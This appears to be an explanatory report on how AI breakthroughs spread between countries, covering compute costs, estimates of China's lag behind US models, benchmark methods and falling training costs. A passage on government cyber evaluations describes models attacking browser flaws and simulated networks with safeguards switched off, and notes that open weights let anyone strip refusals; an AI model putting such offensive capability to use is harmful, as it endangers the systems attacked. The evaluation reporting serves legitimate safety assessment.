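# How AI breakthroughs in one country spread to others and affect security and international norms

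## What spreads when one country makes an AI breakthrough

The international diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of AI capabilities, their use, and rules about them from one country to others. It usually begins when someone in one country demonstrates a breakthrough, which is a new capability or a new method that makes one possible. In the 2020s, the breakthroughs that most concern governments have come in general-purpose models, which can each converse, write software, solve mathematical problems and draw up plans. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them, and a capability that one company demonstrates has usually appeared in another country within months.

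"Reasoning" models are a recent example. Until 2024 developers had improved their models mainly by using more computing power to train them. That autumn OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced models that also do better when they work longer on a problem before answering. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues report in *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper, that performance on many hard problems jumped at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known abroad, soon had its own reasoning model. According to *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), that model briefly matched the best American one in February 2025.

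### What goes into a frontier model

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, gives the model text with the next word hidden, measures how far its prediction is from the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions over enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores.

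An AI breakthrough starts with finding a procedure that works. Pruet and colleagues note that in 2006 researchers found it very hard to train a network with more than two hidden layers of computation; six years later, a Toronto team trained one with eight and beat every earlier system at recognising images. Training also requires data, and leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The work also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips running together and who remember which experiments failed.

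And it needs compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. For training, the unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models only the weights used count. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would finish the training in about five weeks, while one thousand would need nearly a year. A company with too few chips can therefore be late with a model even if it knows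 exactly how to build it.

### Using a model without building it

Most users never have a copy of the model. They send text over the internet to the developer's computers and get text back, either in a chat window or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send the requests. The weights stay with the developer, who can refuse a request, keep records, or block a whole country. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, the most common form of release in Stanford HAI's count.

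Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, run the model on any machines with enough memory and speed, retrain it for another purpose, and remove the refusals that the developer trained in, all without the developer's permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies once they are out. But having the weights is not enough to make the next model. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of those 95 models and published it as open source for only four. A country may be able to run a frontier model for years before anyone there can train one.

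### Capability, use and rules

Capability here means the ability to build a model or to run one independently. It is easily confused with use, and both are easily confused with the beliefs and rules that form around a technology. An invented example may help to distinguish them.

Suppose a company in country A launches a model in January that can read the control software of a power grid and find the faults an attacker would exploit. In September, a company in country B matches it and publishes the weights. That same day, a laboratory in country C that could never have trained such a model starts running it on rented chips. The capability takes eight months to reach B and hardly any longer to reach C.

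Use of the model spread on a different schedule from its weights. A grid operator in C subscribed to the original service in February and was using it to fix its software by spring, months before anyone in C had the weights. Although the model was available in A from the first day, A's army took three years to allow it on a military network, because officers had to write procedures, clear staff and decide who would be responsible for mistakes.

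Beliefs spread fastest. B's defence ministry rewrote its budget in the week of the January launch because it now knew such a model could be built. Rules spread slowly. A's parliament took two years to require safety tests for these models, and C copied the law a year after that. By then, the weights from B were on computers in dozens of countries with no such law.

Real cases are messier, but different things do spread at different speeds. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well the organisation absorbs it; he compared a military that cannot do so to a man with a feast before him and his jaw wired shut. Among the general public, most of the countries that use AI the most are not the ones that build it. Microsoft publishes the best-known figures. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*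 (2026) uses "diffusion" to mean only use, defined as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, against 18.8% worldwide, as TechCentral.ie's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reported. The United States came 21st, with 33.0%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*.

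These numbers are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Microsoft estimates them from its own usage data, adjusting for device markets, internet access and population. It does not yet count every newer service, and it expects wider coverage to raise China's figure in particular, as ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* explains. Someone who tried a chatbot once also counts the same as someone who works with it all day, and the numbers don't cover how ministries and armies use AI.

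DeepSeek's model changed investors' minds about how many chips a good AI model needs. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day after the model appeared in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Legislation came later and varied by country. Gil and Perrault note in the foreword to the *AI Index Report* (2026) that in 2025 the European Union's first AI prohibitions took effect and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law, while the United States moved towards deregulation. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted that year came from developing countries new to the subject.

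### Who builds, who supplies and who buys

At the end of 2026, the very top of the field is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. In China, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and many others maintain their own model families. Gul sees this as a kind of insurance, because the country could still compete if one or two of them failed. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi was also the strongest open-weight model anywhere. By most estimates, the best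 Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year.

The number of other countries at the frontier depends on where the cutoff is set. Using the research group Epoch AI's hand-picked catalogue of notable models, Stanford HAI counted 50 American models in 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* uses a generous cutoff, the world's top 200 models, and lists seven countries with at least one: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, which is consistent with the number of models and the compute behind them. South Korea is harder to place because Microsoft's figures put its best model less than a month behind China's, according to Campus Technology's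 *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

The chips come from a different set of countries. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, but Nvidia does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms supply other chipmaking equipment and materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned web page whose figures are best taken as rough, puts Japan's share at 55% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits. China's own chipmaking is growing from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips,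 to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Most of the finished chips end up in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other figures show a smaller gap, with the two countries together holding 86% of data-centre capacity, 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China. But those figures measure electrical power across all kinds of data centres, many of them full of ordinary servers, so they are a poor guide to who could train a frontier model.

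Other countries mainly buy access to AI models. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the world in AI use, but neither is among the seven countries Microsoft identifies as model builders. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a group of middle powers (the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea) that hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain and to profit as much from using AI well as others do from inventing it. He doubts they can escape dependence on the United States and China if models keep needing more and more energy, chips and capital. A buyer's position is also weaker than its usage suggests, because a company that provides a model as a service can withdraw it in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

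### Why "national" is a loose word

"American breakthrough" and "Chinese breakthrough" are shorthand for something a company did. Statistics that count models by country also depend on a convention. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

AI researchers move between countries. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number of them stay to work there. American laboratories have long recruited from this group, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Money also crosses borders. Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX are partners in Stargate, the data-centre venture that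 OpenAI announced in 2025.

Hardware is the most complicated part. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but rent them from cloud companies, sometimes abroad. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a Chinese model may be trained in a third country on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for some years where they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. One exception is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

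Governments do not own what their companies invent. Between 2013 and 2024, the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants, while private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Segal writes that the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons and labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, he argues, the Communist Party is clearly in charge and sets the long-term strategy, but the interests of firms and the state do not always coincide. A government that wants to limit AI therefore has to work through companies whose staff, suppliers and customers are partly outside its reach.

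### What a limit at home could achieve

If an advance crosses borders within months, what can any group of countries achieve by limiting it at home?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would ever be enough; the people she asked in Washington had no clear answer. Amodei's argument assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption. It argues that Chinese companies save effort by following closely, as a cyclist does in another rider's slipstream, so an American slowdown would slow them too and a good part of the American lead would survive.

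## How far behind the leading country the others are

Amodei's argument and ChinaTalk's reply both depend on how large the American lead over China is. Most estimates published in 2026 put it between one and eight months. They differ mainly because analysts use different tests and different methods of converting scores into months.

### From scores to months

Analysts measure the lag by calculating an overall test score for the best Chinese model and finding when an American model first reached that score. Exact matches are rare because each company releases a new model only every few weeks or months.

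Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026, has 157.3. That falls between the scores of the best American models of February and March, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2 on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6 on 5 March), which puts Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores stay fixed, the lag is at least seven months at the bottom of that range and could be as short as three at the top.

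Epoch AI has also estimated that the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese score so far and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On Epoch AI's later figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026.

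The average lag is longer than the lag on the day a Chinese model launches, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in the ECI table was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had been ahead of its score for seven months. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months overnight. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and cited Kimi K3's win over the top American models in one coding ranking. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on Artificial Analysis's index as newer models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

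All these figures look backwards, to when the leader was where the follower is now. A government that is thinking of slowing down also needs to know how long the follower will take to reach today's best model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both. If progress is steady, they work out as follows:

backward-looking lag = gap in score ÷ leader's yearly gain

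forward-looking lag = gap in score ÷ follower's yearly gain

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only when both countries improve at the same speed. The blogger scaling01 fitted trend lines to ECI scores and got a backward-looking lag of about six months. To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave central estimates of 8.6 and 8.8 months, with a range from 6.6 to 12.5. These forecasts rest on a few data points per company, so they are much less certain than the backward-looking figure.

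Lags are usually longer outside the United States and China. Mistral Medium 3.5, a French model from April 2026, scores 142.5 in the ECI table, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which launched about 16 months earlier, in December 2024.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. But on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

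CAISI's method follows item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students and questions on one scale. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI's software searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. A model that solves 60% of a set of hard tasks can therefore rank above one that solves 80% of a set of easy tasks.

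The same formula can be written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches its scale so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, a difference of 460:

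3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are thus about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, which puts the true multiple between about 10 and 16. The same multiple produces very different gaps in success rates on easy and hard tasks. Where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice, but where DeepSeek succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time.

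The scores on the nine tests show a similar pattern. In the total, CAISI weights five fields equally, and weights the tests within each field equally.

| Test | Field | Share of total | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 10% | 78% | 44% |
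| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek is far behind on three tests and close on six. Two of the three are held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep private so that developers cannot train on them. This fits the suspicion that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known public tests. But the third, a hacking test, draws on a public training site, and the gap there is just as wide. The difficulty of the tests probably matters too, since both models score 90% or more on the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap.

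The three tests on which DeepSeek does badly carry half the total weight, partly because hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. Other reasonable weights would give a shorter lag. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and when CAISI published the evaluation, it had promised a fuller account of its method but not yet published one.

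CAISI also has an interest in the answer, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which enforces the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, CAISI announced its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models under a headline about their "Shortcomings and Risks" and warned of possible harm to US national security. DeepSeek has an interest too, in choosing tests that make its product look good. Epoch AI, a private research group that uses a different formula and a different mix of tests, also places DeepSeek V4 Pro next to GPT-5, with a score of 149.2 against GPT-5's 150.

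However, eight months may overstate the lag for China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher on the ECI. Its score of 151 was better than that of any American model before Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. That would put China about five or six months behind, although the error margins of the two Chinese models overlap.

### A gap of 2.7%

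Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

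chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The American lead was 39 points. By the formula, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a small advantage.

The 2.7% is 39 points divided by a rating of about 1,450, but this percentage isn't meaningful because only differences between ratings matter in an Elo system. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to almost 9%. The 39 points also can't be compared with CAISI's 460, even though CAISI calls its scale Elo too. Arena's ratings are based on which answer people prefer, and many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. CAISI instead measures which tasks the models solve, and many of those are hard. Chinese models could therefore be nearly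 as pleasant to use as American ones and still be months behind on difficult work.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a similar 3% in October 2026, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of tests, and the leading Anthropic model 83.4. These are scores on tasks, with a real zero, so they can be compared as percentages. But the gap was much wider on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published the same month. An updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on it, little more than half the 58 scored by the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

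Before version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese models had looked better on it than on most others. Using an earlier version, scaling01 had put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind and calculated that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 if the trends held. In version 5, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers, and the top model's lead over the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from three points to 12. This change can't all be attributed to the private material, because Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests, added two and made others harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. It trailed most in science and on difficult exam questions.

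The gap widened again in November with Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware suggested, without giving a calculation, that Chinese models might soon be nine months behind, partly because tighter rules on renting chips were delaying them. It also cited a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

Qian notes that evaluations have kept showing Chinese models behind, while people in Washington have kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks many of these people never got over the shock of DeepSeek's model in early 2025.

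### Open-weight models and hacking

For some purposes, the time until anyone can download a capability matters more than the lag between countries. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap is largely the same as the one between countries.

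The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI refitted its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits. If catching up requires a higher score, the average lag is six months. The average gap in score was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which would make the true gap larger still.

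The size of the gap also depends on whether a model counts as open before anyone can download it. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but not yet released them. The best models with downloadable weights were 26 points behind the leader.

Governments pay particular attention to how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at this, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. That result covers only hacking, though Tom's Hardware reported it as a gap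 in general intelligence.

Kimi K3 had just beaten every American rival at designing web pages, but it was well behind them at breaking into computers when UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in the week after its launch. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on 20 of 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no one defending it.

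UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have safeguards against requests to carry out attacks, while Kimi K3 attempted these tasks without having any safeguards switched off. The practical gap may therefore be smaller than the measured one for someone who wants to use a model in an attack.

### What a lag in months leaves out

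Most estimates of the lag count from a model's public launch, but companies have their models before then. According to the blogger scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, reached the public only in June. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than these estimates. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for a month of difference. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders don't know how good those are.

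The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason. A seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and about eight points at the faster one.

Even if the follower's lag in months stays the same, the gap in the length of tasks the models can do can grow. scaling01 cites a trend in which the length of programming tasks that models can complete in half of attempts doubles about every four months, measured by how long the tasks take a person. If the leading country's best model can do one-hour tasks and the follower is seven months behind on the same trend, the follower's best model can do tasks of about 18 minutes. A year later, the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks and the follower's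 can do tasks of nearly two and a half hours. The lag is still seven months and the ratio is unchanged, but the difference has grown from 42 minutes of work to more than five and a half hours.

If a government fears that a rival's models will gain a particular ability, such as breaking into a power grid without human help, the lag in months is roughly how long it has to prepare. If the two countries are already using their models against each other, the gap in ability matters more than the lag, and it can widen even while the lag stays the same.

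## Why repeating a breakthrough gets cheaper

Developers who repeat a breakthrough usually pay less for it than the developer who made it. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of rented computing power to train. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from these examples and builds a simple model of which developers can train which AI systems, and when.

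Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues put both into one expression:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test. Both improve from year to year. The paper uses "compute efficiency" to mean the overall relationship between spending and performance.

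### The access effect and the performance effect

When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Each developer also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), and the biggest spenders benefit from this as much as other developers do.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company is training models far beyond X, so the order of the three has not changed. If the example is right, dangerous capabilities will also appear first at a few large developers.

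The leaders have spent more and more, although the example assumes that nobody's budget changes. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A small developer with a flat budget can therefore reach an old capability but have a smaller fraction of the leader's compute than before.

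### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a certain performance costs C0 today and the cost falls by a factor g every year. After t years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

A developer with budget B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B. Solving for t gives:

waiting time in years = ln(C0 / B) / ln(g)

| Budget compared with the leader's | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
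| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

Because of the logarithm, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

A developer with a growing budget waits less. If it multiplies its budget by h every year, g × h replaces g in the formula. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute but expands it fivefold a year, as the leaders have done, would match the leader's current model in about ten months at g = 3, eight months at g = 6 and six months at g = 16. These waits are close to the measured lag between the best American and Chinese models. The agreement is only suggestive, though, because outsiders rarely know how much compute a particular model used and Chinese developers have other ways of catching up.

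Most published values of g measure savings in compute, so they apply to a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips. For a developer with a tenth of the money, g must also include the yearly gain in operations per dollar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that gain at about 1.3 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) at about 1.5. If better methods alone give g = 3, the wait to repeat a breakthrough falls from 2.1 years to 1.7 with the first estimate or 1.5 with the second. A country that cannot buy the newer chips does not get this part of the saving.

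### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early estimate from OpenAI, found that matching the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than it had originally, a 1.7-fold reduction per year. For language models, the usual estimate is about a threefold reduction per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) traces this figure to a 2024 study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the reduction was about fourfold per year.

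Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined test scores that also underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared large and small models within three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then worked out b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute follows from the two numbers:

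g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives g = 4, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives g = 20. The 95% intervals across the three families run from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated g more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, Scher picked out the first model from 2023 to 2025 to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives g for that level. The median across the levels was 16. An average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the levels Scher trusted more,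 was about 60.

The results for single levels ran from 2 to about 30,000. The highest came from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later, using far less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. The result was so high because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because anyone had found a vastly better training method in that week. One commenter thought that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which both supposedly used compute inefficiently, explained most of the fast progress. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44.

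Scher also checked the trend on two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, g, the factor by which the required training compute falls each year, would be about 40. But both models come from one company, and the later one is a reasoning model, which needs less training compute partly because it uses more when answering. Scher's overall estimate of g is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

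Anson Ho, first author of the Rosetta Stone paper, later compared the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He thinks all the estimates miss some of the gains from the later stages of training, which would make them too low, but that developers also tune models to well-known tests, which would make them too high. Under Ho's interval, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait between seven months and more than three years to repeat a breakthrough. A treaty limit on training compute would have to fall at the same uncertain rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this problem, using a range from 3 to 60.

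### Why catching up differs from leading

Scher's figures are higher than most others partly because he measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress can be measured from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with something that never happened, such as a developer in 2012 using the methods of 2012 with a hundred times as much compute.

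A follower knows that the capability is possible and often has some idea which methods produced it, while the leader had to discover both. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. The leader pays for those failed large experiments, and a follower can avoid them by starting with the methods that worked.

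Followers can also train on text that a stronger model wrote. This may cut the compute needed for an existing capability many times over, but it does little for the company with the strongest model, which has no stronger one to learn from. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained this way, to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. Scher included them, arguing that followers will use whatever models exist. Scher's choice is better for studying how capabilities spread between countries, so the estimate of 6 may be too low for that purpose even if it is good for the frontier.

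### Do small developers converge on the leaders?

In the example of the three developers, the large company stays ahead indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues allow for an exception when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further spending barely improves them and latecomers can catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think something similar will happen much more widely. "Meek" models are models trained on a small budget, and the three MIT researchers argue that diminishing returns will eventually bring them close to the best ones, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. Their argument rests on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word of a text.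 The avoidable part shrinks with compute according to a power law:

avoidable loss = A × compute^(−α)

In a widely used version of this law, a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve the avoidable loss, which makes α about 0.15. Each extra dollar the leader spends therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before.

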